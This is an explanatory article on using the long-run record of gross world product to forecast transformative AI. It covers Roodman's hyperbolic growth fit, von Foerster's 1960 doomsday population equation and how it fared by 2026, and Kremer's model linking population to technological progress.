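# Long-run economic growth as evidence on when transformative AI will arrive

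## What is the long-run growth argument about AI timing?

The long-run growth argument uses the history of the world economy, with almost no reference to AI research, to estimate when very powerful artificial intelligence will arrive. It relies on estimates of gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year, going back to about 10,000 BCE. Much of the recent discussion comes from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organization, now called Coefficient Giving, that wanted to know how urgently to fund work on the risks of AI. David Roodman fitted an equation to the GWP record in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). A year later, his colleague Tom Davidson published a long report for Open Philanthropy on whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times faster than it does now.

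In outline, the argument goes like this:

1. Over thousands of years, the world economy grew faster as it got larger.
2. A simple equation with that property fits the record well. Extended forward, it reaches infinite output around the middle of this century.
3. Infinite output is impossible, but growth might still rise enormously, and AI is the likeliest thing to make it rise.
4. So AI powerful enough to transform the economy may be only decades away.

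### Why take an outside view?

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished two ways of forecasting. Someone planning a new kitchen takes an inside view, based on the details of the project, if they add up the days for plumbing, wiring and tiling. They take an outside view if they expect it to take about as long as their neighbors' kitchens did. Kahneman and Tversky found in 1979 that people forecast more accurately when they supplement the inside view with the outside view, and project managers and political forecasters have since adopted the idea.

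Roodman sketches a sensible inside view of growth, which suggests that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. World population was growing at about 1% a year when he wrote, and even the United Nations' high projection has that rate falling to 0.7% by 2100. Output per person in the United States has grown at an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. Countries that grow much faster are mostly catching up, and they slow down once they have caught up, as Japan did. But the same style of reasoning would have worked badly before the big changes of the past. As Davidson points out, an economist in 1600 would have been unlikely to imagine the events that led to the industrial revolution.

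Forecasts of AI timing based on other methods can disagree widely. Ajeya Cotra, another Open Philanthropy researcher, started from estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain and arrived at about an 80% chance of human-level AI by 2100. Davidson's summary of the growth report says that his own earlier forecast, based on analogies with other technological developments, was about 20%. The two forecasts define human-level AI slightly differently, but that explains little of the gap. Even crude evidence is useful here if its errors have different causes, and the GWP record does not depend on anyone's opinion about brains or computer chips.

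### What the record looks like

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time is also constant. An economy that grows 3% a year doubles about every 23 years. For modest rates, the doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the percentage.

The world economy has not behaved like this. The table gives average growth rates calculated from the GWP series Roodman assembled, with the doubling time each rate implies.

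| Period | GWP growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005% | 15,000 years |
| 5000–4000 BCE | 0.035% | 2,000 years |
| 1–1000 CE | 0.04% | 1,600 years |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% | 420 years |
| 1700–1820 | 0.5% | 130 years |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 33 years |
| 1950–2000 | 3.9% | 18 years |
| 2000–2019 | 3.7% | 19 years |

The early entries are rough reconstructions, and the table is too short to show how uneven the rise was, with growth slower in the first millennium CE than in the millennium before it. Still, if growth were exponential, every number in the middle column would be the same, and no plausible correction to the ancient figures would make them so. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, found the same acceleration when they plotted the logarithm of world population and of world GDP against time.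 Exponential growth makes a straight line on such a plot, but both series curved upward.

Davidson makes the argument without algebra. Annual growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If the next tenfold rise is faster by a similar proportion, growth will reach 30% within a few decades.

### The equation

Write y for GWP and g for its growth rate. The simplest equation in which growth rises with size is

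g = s · y^B

Here s is a constant that sets the pace of growth, and B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to the size of the economy. If B is zero, the growth rate doesn't depend on size, so growth is exponential. If B is above zero, growth is hyperbolic, meaning the percentage growth rate rises as output rises. With B = 1, for instance, an economy twice as large has twice the percentage growth rate.

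To see where this leads, recall that a growth rate is the change in y per unit of time divided by y. The equation therefore says

dy/dt = s · y^(1+B)

Collecting the y terms on one side and integrating, starting from a present level y₀, gives output after t years:

y(t) = (y₀^(−B) − s · B · t)^(−1/B)

The term in brackets shrinks steadily as t increases. It carries a negative exponent, so output shoots up as the bracket approaches zero and becomes infinite when it gets there. That happens at

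t = y₀^(−B) / (s · B)

Mathematicians call such a point a finite-time singularity. Exponential growth has none, since an exponential curve gets as large as one likes but is finite on every date. The formula also simplifies. Today's growth rate is s · y₀^B, so y₀^(−B)/s is just one divided by today's growth rate, and

time left until the singularity = 1 / (B · g)

Both s and the size of the economy have dropped out, so anyone who accepts the equation needs only the current growth rate and a value for B.

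Take B = 0.55, the value Roodman prefers. Growth doubles whenever y^0.55 doubles, which requires output to rise by a factor of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. For an economy now growing at 3% a year, the time left is 1/(0.55 × 0.03), about 61 years. The path there looks like this:

| Growth rate | Output (start = 1) | Years left |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 | 61 |
| 6% | 3.5 | 30 |
| 12% | 12 | 15 |
| 24% | 44 | 8 |
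| 48% | 155 | 4 |

Each doubling of the growth rate takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 61 years. The equation cannot describe a real economy all the way to infinite output, but the forecast date hardly depends on that last stretch. Growth on this path passes 30% a year about six years before the singularity, when output is about 66 times its starting level. Using 30% growth as the endpoint therefore moves the forecast only about six years earlier.

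The date depends heavily on the values used for B and g. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which uses a different GWP series by the economist Bradford DeLong, finds values of B between 0.5 and 0.75. An economy growing 1% a year would reach the singularity in 200 years at the lower value and 133 years at the higher one. The actual growth rate of 2000–2019, with B = 0.55, puts the singularity in the late 2060s. Roodman's median date is 2047, because his fitted curve has the economy of 2019 growing at about 7% a year, roughly twice the real figure. If growth stays level instead of rising, the time left stays level too, so the predicted date moves one year later every year.

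### Transformative AI and explosive growth

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, introduced the idea of transformative AI in 2016. Stanford's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) gives his definition as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. People can disagree about what counts as comparable, and Cotra replaced this definition with a number. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the podcast AXRP, she described her test as whether AI makes economic growth ten times faster. The world economy grows at 2–3% a year, so AI would have to raise that to 20–30%. At 20%, it would double in just under four years.

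Davidson uses "explosive growth" to mean GWP growth above 30% a year, whatever the cause. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, keep the threshold but require GWP to exceed its highest previous level by 30%. This excludes rebounds that aren't economic transformations, such as 40% growth in one year of recovery after a catastrophe halves world output.

The growth argument is about AI that has a visible effect on world output, and neither definition mentions what an AI system can do. A system might outperform people at many tasks and still not be transformative in Cotra's sense, if businesses adopt it slowly or if the tasks it cannot do delay the rest.

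### How AI enters the argument

The GWP series contains no information about AI. Someone who accepts the equation has reason to expect faster growth, but needs a further reason to think AI will cause it.

Economists have given a good deal of support to the claim that sufficiently capable AI would cause growth to explode. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review the theory in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate. The long-run growth argument needs the converse claim, that if growth explodes, AI will have been the cause, because it reasons backward from an explosion to AI. The case for this second claim rests mostly on ruling out other causes. Roodman calls AI "the most plausible cause" of a great increase in output. He observed in 2020 that people had already built machines for locomotion, flight, vision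 and calculation, and that a machine as good as a person at making and carrying out plans in complex surroundings would open up major new possibilities for production.

If AI with a comparable effect on growth does not arrive this century, Davidson gives explosive growth a probability of about 2%, though he allows that 5–10% could be reasonable. It might come from computer emulations of human brains, radical biotechnology, or something nobody has thought of. His estimate is low because he believes that growing numbers of people drove past acceleration, so a repeat would need some new way of multiplying minds or making them more capable. That is a theory about how growth works, so the argument relies partly on an inside view at the step that connects growth to AI.

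An economy whose growth follows a curve that heads for infinity could also collapse. Roodman concludes in his less technical essay, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), that any system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable, and that the future could bring either an explosion or an implosion, for instance through environmental damage.

People have used the argument in two ways. The more ambitious, which requires a much stronger argument, is to treat the projected date as a rough forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. The more modest, which was Davidson's purpose, is to check forecasts made by other means against the growth record. Cotra's draft report gave transformative AI about a 50% chance by 2050, which sounds like an extraordinary claim. Growth of around 3% a year until 2100 would rule out transformative AI this century on her definition, so Davidson asked whether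 economic history gives strong reason to expect such growth.

The best evidence that growth might continue at its recent pace comes from the richest economies, where output per person has grown steadily at about 2% a year for 150 years. If that trend continues to 2100, growth stays far below explosive, even after adding a little for population growth and for poorer countries catching up.

Davidson gives the steady trend more weight for the near future because its data are more recent and much better. He gives the accelerating trend more weight as the horizon lengthens. Based on the two trends alone, he would neither confidently expect explosive growth by 2100 nor confidently rule it out. This conclusion is enough for the modest use of the argument, but the ambitious use needs some reason to think that growth still tends to accelerate as it did in the distant past.

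## What did the 1960 doomsday equation predict, and what happened?

One forecast from a hyperbolic curve can already be checked against what happened. *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, published in *Science* by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity late in 2026. Its equation is the one in the previous section with population in place of GWP, so its record is some guide to how far to trust a fitted curve that heads for infinity.

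### The equation and the fit

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. In the standard logistic model, the growth rate falls in a straight line as numbers rise, until the population levels off. Fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes behave roughly like this. Von Foerster and colleagues thought humans might be different because they can communicate and so form coalitions, whereas creatures that can't communicate mostly compete with one another. With enough coalitions, they suggested, the whole population is like a single player in a game against nature, and extra people make that player stronger.

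To express this, they let the growth rate rise with the population N:

growth rate = a₀ · N^(1/k)

Here a₀ and k are constants to estimate from the data. The paper calls the growth rate "productivity", but it means births minus deaths per person per year, which is different from an economist's output per worker. In the notation of the previous section, 1/k is B. The solution is

N = K / τ^k

where τ is the number of years left until doomsday and K is another constant. The growth rate at any moment is k/τ, so it goes to infinity along with the population.

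For data they used 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and they dropped any that looked like copies of one another. They then chose the values that made the squared gaps between curve and estimates as small as possible:

- doomsday: 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K: (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k: 0.990 ± 0.009

The typical gap between an estimate and the curve (the root mean square deviation) was about 7%, a close fit for a curve with three adjustable numbers.

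Because k is so close to 1, the formula puts world population at roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. The curve reaches 2 billion in 1933, within a few years of the real date. The population doubles each time half the remaining years pass. (The paper gives a doubling time of 0.445 times the years left, but its formula yields 0.50.) Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, and that on the curve the doubling time shrinks to five years in 2016 and six months by late 2025.

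The authors then consider how reliable such an extrapolation could be. They say that if Charlemagne had known the equation and used the population evidence available in his day, he could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960 the remaining uncertainty was about ten years, since the authors had to extend their data by only 4%. They don't show the calculation. They also judge these imaginary forecasts against the date from their 1960 fit, which was itself still a forecast.

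### How much of it was a joke?

The exact day was a joke, since November 13 was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The fitted value of 2026.87 falls in mid-November, but its margin of error is five and a half years either way, which gives a range from 2021 to 2032.

Several asides in the paper are jokes too. One extends the curve backward to a lone "Adam", who must have lived 200 billion years ago, several times even the highest estimates of the age of the universe. Another suggests space travel as a cure for overpopulation, with the regrettable condition that the travelers could never be allowed to come home.

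Von Foerster used the equation to draw attention to a real worry, according to *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, TIME's news report on the paper. He did not expect an infinite number of people, but he thought a population growing at an ever-increasing rate must run into trouble. Unlike the followers of Thomas Malthus, he did not expect famine. The paper argues that technology had kept people fed for a hundred generations and would do so for at least three more, so our descendants would run out of room before they ran out of food. The prediction about food has held up fairly well. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, judges that human ingenuity has kept the world mostly fed.

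The paper also made a serious practical proposal for a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population that would hold numbers steady at whatever level people preferred. In 1960 that meant cutting the birth rate roughly in half, to a little over two children per family. The paper listed heavy taxes on larger families among the possible methods.

Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, thinks it was more deeply ironic. Rocha (2026), *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, replied to a *Science* retrospective that treated the equation as a failed prediction. According to Rocha, von Foerster wanted to show that past data can't predict a system able to adapt and regulate itself. The 1960 paper supports this reading only in part. It says that people can control their population, but it also gives error bars for the date of doomsday and describes the curve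 as an adequate summary of two millennia. It looks like von Foerster and his coauthors fitted the curve in earnest and hoped its absurd conclusion would persuade people to change course.

### Ahead of schedule

The paper provoked a long argument, which Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists in order. *Science* printed two batches of letters in 1961, including one from the demographer Ansley Coale. In 1962 von Foerster and his co-authors published a further reply, *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*. Demographers use "projection" for what would follow from stated assumptions and "forecast" for what they expect to happen. The doomsday date was a projection in this sense, since the paper's subtitle makes it conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years.

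*Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, 2025) summarizes the objections of demographers, who disliked the forecast of extinction and the lack of a proper model behind it, and found the equation suspiciously simple. Demographers calculate the total from births, deaths, migration and the ages of the people now alive. Their method has problems too, and published forecasts for 2100 range from 4 billion to 15 billion. But it shows when families start to get smaller, whereas the doomsday equation tracks only the total population.

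For thirty years, though, the total population supported von Foerster's equation. The mathematician James Serrin published *Is Doomsday on Target?* in *Science* in 1975, and Stuart Umpleby, who compiled the list, published *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* there in 1987. The table compares the equation's value at the start of each year with the actual population in that year.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) | Actual as share of equation |
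|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 107% |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 114% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 107% |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 99% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 89% |
| 2011 | 11.6 | 7.0 | 60% |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 | 17% |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 | 4% |

Umpleby's title was correct, but the population's lead over the curve was already shrinking. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s, just after the paper came out. From 1974 to 1987 it averaged 1.7% a year, while the equation required 2.2%. Because the population had started out above the curve, it didn't fall below it until about 1993. The historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs interviewed, also thinks the equation began to lose accuracy that year. Moffett (1994) put the population at about 5.6 billion in the summer of 1994, when the curve had just passed 5.7 billion.

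After that, the equation's predictions quickly diverged from the actual population. For 2023, the equation gives 47 billion people in January and 54 billion in July, or roughly 50 billion for the year. The actual population was about 8 billion.

About 8.3 billion people were alive on November 13, 2026. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) gives the United Nations projection for July 1 of that year as 8.30 billion, with growth of 0.83% a year. Shendruk notes that the birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. This is the cut proposed in the paper, but it happened mostly because people chose smaller families as they grew richer. The population is still growing because death rates have fallen too. In Gibbs's article, Cohen objects that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. This is true of the equation but a little unfair to the paper, whose last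 section is about getting people to have fewer children.

### Later dates

Other researchers have fitted similar curves and obtained other dates. One of these curves is for output, so it is the most similar to the GWP argument. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* fits economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of world GDP for the years 1 to 1973 almost perfectly with a constant divided by the square of the time left until output becomes infinite (B = 0.5 in the previous section's notation). The best fit puts that date at July 23, 2005. To stay on the curve, the world economy would have had to grow 34-fold between 1973 and 2000.

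Johansen and Sornette fitted financial series as well as population and GDP, and in 2001 they put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years. They knew population growth had already peaked, and took the slowdown as a sign that the world was entering a transition to a new regime.

Their population fits show how loosely the data constrain the date. Yakovenko (2025) reports in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that they tried singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050. The exponent that von Foerster called k came out at 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. A larger exponent can offset a later date, and even 2040 and 2050 gave decent fits to the record up to 2000. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues note more generally that when all the data lie far from the singularity, the fitted parameters will have large errors even if the curve appears to follow the data accurately.

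Victor Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, revisited the question by plotting one divided by the population from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Hyperbolic growth with k = 1 appears on this plot as a straight line sloping down to zero, and the singularity is the date when the line would reach zero. The points lie close to a straight line only from about 1700 to 2000. Growth before then was much slower. It was roughly exponential until 3000 BCE and faster than exponential after that. Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and finds that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in proportion to population over the same three centuries.

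The straight section points to 2030, close to the date predicted in 1960, but the points after 2000 bend away before the line reaches zero. Yakovenko therefore replaces the time remaining, τ, with √(τ² + 32²), with the 32 years fitted to the data. This makes almost no difference when doomsday is centuries away, but near doomsday it keeps the denominator above zero, so population reaches a rounded peak instead of rising to infinity. World population would peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then fall as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion in 2062.

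Demographers at the United Nations (2024) instead project that world population will peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then decline slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100. Yakovenko notes that his date is roughly compatible with the lowest scenarios, and that the UN has been moving its expected peak earlier. He also says that a delay of a decade or two would not change his main findings.

His peak already looks too low and too early. The UN figure of 8.30 billion for 2026 is above his maximum, but this isn't conclusive because he fitted World Bank figures, which run slightly lower. The growth rate is a better check. His formula implies growth of less than 0.4% in 2026, while the UN projects about twice that. The steep decline after 2030 is even less well supported, because it comes from squaring τ, which makes the curve symmetrical around the peak, and not from evidence about future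 births and deaths.

### Why did such a good fit give such a bad forecast?

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" presents it as reassuring that its forecast extends the data by only 4%. That is right in calendar time, since the forecast adds 69 years to nearly two thousand. But the paper forecasts population, and most of the growth on its curve happens at the end. The curve rises from about 95 million people at the time of Christ to 2.7 billion in 1958, slightly less than five doublings, and then doubles four more times by the start of 2023. So the forecast covered almost as much growth as the entire record before it, in conditions that no earlier population had experienced.

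The record was also less uniform than it appeared in 1960. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues find that world population stayed near 200 million for more than five hundred years in antiquity, whereas the 1960 curve has it rising throughout. Early population figures are uncertain, so some of the disagreement may come from the estimates. Like Yakovenko, they find that the curve fits well for only about three centuries, in their case roughly the 290 years before the 1960s. Yakovenko's results also make the claim about Elizabeth I hard to believe. His fit to today's population figures for the period before 1700, which uses a slightly more complicated formula, reaches infinity in 3130, eleven centuries after the predicted date of 2026.

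The assumed link between population size and growth rate stopped holding after 1960. Under the values fitted in 1960, a population of 8.3 billion should grow at about 4.5% a year, more than five times the actual rate. A more precise date would not have corrected this error. The 7% deviation measured how well the link had described the past and did not indicate that it was about to fail.

We can update the predicted date with the formula from the previous section, time left = 1/(B · g). With the fitted value of k, B is 1.01, so the 2026 growth rate of 0.83% puts the singularity about 119 years away, around 2145. In 1960 it was 67 years away, around 2027. The predicted date has therefore moved almost 120 years later in 66 years.

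## Why would a larger world economy grow faster?

Von Foerster and his coauthors attributed accelerating population growth to people's ability to form coalitions. Economists' more specific explanation starts from an unusual property of ideas. Only one farmer can use a plow at a time, but any number can use the idea of a plow at once. Economists call plows rival goods and ideas nonrival goods. Thomas Jefferson, whom Roodman quotes, compared sharing an idea to lighting one candle from another, which doesn't dim the first.

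An invention takes the same resources to develop whether a thousand people use it or a billion, and a larger population contains more people who might come up with it. In *Population Change and Aggregate Output* (1960), Simon Kuznets argued that as population rises there will be more geniuses, whose discoveries can benefit everyone. Julian Simon later made a similar argument.

Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, put nonrival ideas into the formal theory of growth. One of his examples is iron oxide. By 1990 people had better instructions for using it and could coat videotape with the same material that a century earlier they could only use as a pigment. In Romer's theory, as Charles Jones (2019) explains in *Paul Romer*, growth comes from entrepreneurs and researchers who look for new ideas to profit from.

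Suppose the world had twice as many workers, factories and fields, and used them in the same way. Output would double, because the second half would copy the first. The copy would need no new ideas, so if ideas also improved, output would more than double. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, and Jones, in *Growth and Ideas*, attributes it to ideas being nonrival.

Increasing returns make growth accelerate only if extra output leads to more of the inputs. For most of history it did, because better ideas produced more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas. Davidson's Open Philanthropy report calls this the ideas feedback loop.

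### Kremer's model

Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned the loop into equations. Output Y depends on technology A, population P and land T:

Y = A · P^(2/3) · T^(1/3)

The exponents here use Kremer's generous estimate that land accounts for a third of output. The amount of land never changes, so we can set T to 1. Dividing by P gives income per person:

Y/P = A / P^(1/3)

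If the population doubles and technology stays the same, income per person falls by about a fifth, because more people share the same land.

The next assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. Population grows when income per person is above some level m and shrinks when it is below. Economists often call m subsistence, though it can be higher than what people need to stay alive. In Kremer's simplest version population adjusts immediately, so income per person always equals m. Rearranging gives

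P = (A/m)³

A 1% improvement in technology therefore eventually increases the population by about 3%, but leaves people no richer than before. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) describes this as the central hypothesis of Malthusian theory.

Finally, Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Existing technology helps people invent just as it helps them make goods, so

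dA/dt = a · P · A

where a is research productivity per person. Dividing by A shows that technology grows at the rate a · P. Population grows three times as fast as technology, so

growth rate of P = 3a · P

This is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1. Twice as many people have twice as many ideas each year, so the number of people the land can feed grows at twice the percentage rate. Total output is m · P, so it grows at the same rate as population.

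The model applies to all the people who can exchange ideas, even if the ideas take a long time to spread, and not to single countries. Kremer's example is Belgium, which is rich because it makes good use of technology that was mostly invented elsewhere.

China and India are harder to explain, because both had produced little research for their size when he wrote. If poor people invent less, extra people might slow technology down by making everyone poorer. With land's share at a third, this would happen only if each person's inventiveness rose faster than the cube of income. Even then, the long-run prediction would hold, because in the model population grows in response to better technology, so income per person doesn't fall as population rises.

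### What if inventions get harder?

Kremer's last assumption is convenient but arbitrary. Jones proposed a more general version:

dA/dt = a · P^b · A^c

The exponent b measures how research output responds to the number of people. It is above 1 if each person invents more when they have more colleagues nearby, as Kuznets thought happened in cities, and below 1 if people often duplicate each other's work. The exponent c measures how existing technology affects research. With c = 1, a given population improves technology by the same percentage every year. With c = 0, it adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of existing technology. If c is negative, the absolute amount also shrinks as technology advances.

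The effect of a lower c depends on what population is doing. The table shows how technology grows when b = 1.

| c | Population constant | Population grows at a fixed rate | Population rises with output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | exponentially | ever faster, but never infinite | explodes (B = 1) |
| 0 | in a straight line | settles at a steady rate | explodes (B = 2/3) |
| −1 | slower than a straight line | settles at a lower steady rate | explodes (B = 1/3) |
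| −2 | slower still | settles at a still lower rate | exponentially (B = 0) |

The last column uses Kremer's Malthusian assumption, which gives B = b − (1 − c)/3 for population. Lowering c weakens the acceleration, but growth still explodes for any c above −2, because each 1% improvement in technology adds about 3% more potential inventors, who can make up for inventions getting harder. If the population were constant, any c below 1 would rule out even exponential growth, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out for similar models.

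When population instead grows at a fixed rate n, and c is below 1, technology settles into steady growth at b · n/(1 − c). Jones preferred such values of c because productivity growth did not speed up after the Second World War, although world population kept rising. Kremer shows that the same research equation can fit both the Malthusian past and the modern period, in which population no longer follows output. He assumes that B was 1 in the Malthusian past and that modern productivity grows at 2% a year with population growing at 1%, which gives b = 1.2 and c = 0.4.

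Even if larger populations innovate faster, it doesn't follow that there will be a singularity, a date on which output becomes infinite. Kremer adapted his model from one that the demographer Ronald Lee published in 1988. Roodman notes that population and technology also stimulate each other in Lee's model, but its equations take a different mathematical form. They allow growth to accelerate forever without output becoming infinite on any date.

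### A million years of population growth

Kremer found that the world's population grew faster when it was larger, a relation that would not exist if technology improved at a constant rate whatever the population. Across 37 growth rates from one million BCE to 1990, each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points of extra annual population growth, with a standard error of 0.03. The intercept was close to zero, as the model predicts, and population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates.

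The table compares some of Kremer's growth rates with his estimated slope of 0.524% per billion people. Each recorded rate is an average over the period starting in the year shown.

| Year | Population (millions) | Predicted growth per year | Recorded growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4000 BCE | 7 | 0.004% | 0.07% |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1300 | 360 | 0.19% | −0.03% |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.32% | 0.33% |
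| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.85% | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 2.3% | 1.8% |

The predictions are very good for 1700 and 1900. The Black Death explains the miss in 1300. By 1980 rising incomes were lowering birth rates, which Kremer's fuller model allows for. In 4000 BCE recorded growth was about 19 times the prediction, which is a bigger problem for a theory about all of history. That miss hardly affects the regression, though, because both growth rates are tiny, and most of the close fit comes from the last few centuries.

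Kremer checked whether the result depended on his choices. Using only the data after 200 BCE gave almost the same slope. Three other series of population estimates gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82, and Europe, China and India each showed a positive relation on its own. When he estimated B instead of assuming it was 1, he got values from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on how he weighted the periods and whether he included the years after 1960. That range is too wide to predict an explosion date precisely.

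Random errors in the population figures would tend to hide the relation between population size and growth. If the estimate for one year is too low, growth over the following period looks too fast, so small populations seem to grow quickly. But the early figures may have worse problems than random error. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* traces Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. It also argues that the model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if one estimates a key parameter from newer data.

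Roodman objects that Kremer's method treats each period's random shock as simply added to that period's growth, although a plague or a lucky invention affects growth for a long time afterward. To see how much this mattered, Roodman generated 10,000 artificial histories from a random growth model and estimated B from each. Kremer's method overestimated B by only 0.02 on average, but its estimates were nearly three times as spread out as those from Roodman's own method.

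The regression is strong evidence against constant growth, but much weaker evidence that population caused the acceleration. Kremer acknowledges that some exponential functions of the date can take population's place in the regression. His general research equation has a similar problem. If b = 0 and c = 4, population has no effect on technology, yet B is still 1. He rules this case out with modern data. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War. If c were 4, its growth rate would have become eight times as high, but it did not increase by anything close to that.

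### Regions cut off by rising seas

Kremer's second test compares regions rather than periods. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised sea levels and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the much smaller Flinders Island. Few ideas could travel between these regions until after Columbus. If they began with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster.

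Among regions cut off from one another by sea, those with more land had more advanced technology by 1500. The Old World ranked first, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and calendars. Mainland Australia, whose people were hunter-gatherers, came third. Tasmania came fourth, with no boomerangs, spear-throwers or stone tools with handles. On Flinders Island, the smallest of the five, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that if population made no difference, the chance of the four surviving regions ranking in order of land area would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

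These odds assume that every order would otherwise be equally likely. But large landmasses have other advantages, such as more species to domesticate and more varied climates, and five cases are too few to separate those advantages from the effect of having more people. The test does avoid the main weakness of the regression, which is that almost anything that rose over time might explain the acceleration. A theory in which technology improves everywhere over time, regardless of population, doesn't explain why Tasmania fell behind.

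Kremer also used the model to predict population density in 1500. He set research productivity so that the model matched the Old World's actual density, then calculated density in the other regions.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | Actual people per km² | Predicted people per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
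| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The prediction for Australia is fairly close, and Tasmania's falls within the range of estimates, but the model gives the Americas less than a sixth of their actual density. It also matches the Old World only if the link between population and growth is about six times as strong as in the regression. With a link that strong, the Old World's population would have been growing at about 1.4% a year in 1500 and would have become infinite around 1573. By Kremer's own figures, world population grew at about 0.25% a year in the sixteenth century.

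Kremer suggests several reasons for the mismatch, including that the population estimate for 10,000 BCE may be too low. He also says that the data can't determine the exact relation between starting population and later technology. The comparison supports the idea that large groups innovate faster, but it doesn't help much in choosing a value for B.

In Kremer's simple model, technology never declines, but the Tasmanians had once made bone tools and lost the skill. Kremer notes that if technology can decay, a small enough population may stagnate or die out. He doubts that this mattered much for the world as a whole.

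### From people to the whole economy

Kremer's simple model has no machines or schools, and its people never get richer. To explain growth in an industrial economy, Roodman uses four inputs: labor, capital (such as factories and tools), human capital (skills and education) and technology. People can reinvest output in all four by raising children, building factories, paying for schooling or doing research.

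In his worked example, each input starts at 1 unit and the economy produces 1 unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment adds 1 unit to each input. Doubling labor, capital and human capital doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises from 1 to 4. The next generation can reinvest four times as much, which adds 4 units to each input, raising each from 2 to 6. Each input has tripled, so output rises by a factor of nine, from 4 to 36.

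Continuing for one more generation, and comparing the result with an economy whose technology stays at 1, gives:

| Generation | Output, technology constant | Output, technology growing |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,764 |

Without better technology, the economy doubles every generation, which is exponential growth. With better technology, output rises by factors of 4, 9 and then 49 in successive generations. The example has no singularity because it moves in whole generations. If reinvestment is continuous, each input x grows at the rate dx/dt = x² and output is x². Output then grows at the rate 2x, or twice its square root, so the economy follows the hyperbolic equation with B = 0.5. This is close to the 0.55 that Roodman estimated from the historical record, but the agreement is partly luck because he chose the example's numbers to be simple.

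Roodman also simulated a more realistic economy, in which inputs wear out and each advance makes the next one harder. It starts with many people but little of anything else. Population falls at first, and the economy then barely changes for centuries before it explodes. A small change in the starting values can prevent the explosion. When the three scarce inputs start at 0.03117, output becomes infinite around 1800, but when they start at 0.03107, the economy never escapes poverty. Roodman chose the higher number to get a date near the industrial revolution, so the date is not a successful prediction. But the simulation shows that a feedback loop can be operating throughout a very long period of near-stagnation.

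### Why Solow's model doesn't explode

The standard growth model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, can use the same four inputs without producing explosive growth. In a typical version, people reinvest output in capital and human capital, but labor and technology grow at rates the economist chooses in advance. Economists call inputs exogenous if their growth is set outside the model, as with labor and technology here, and endogenous if the model explains their growth.

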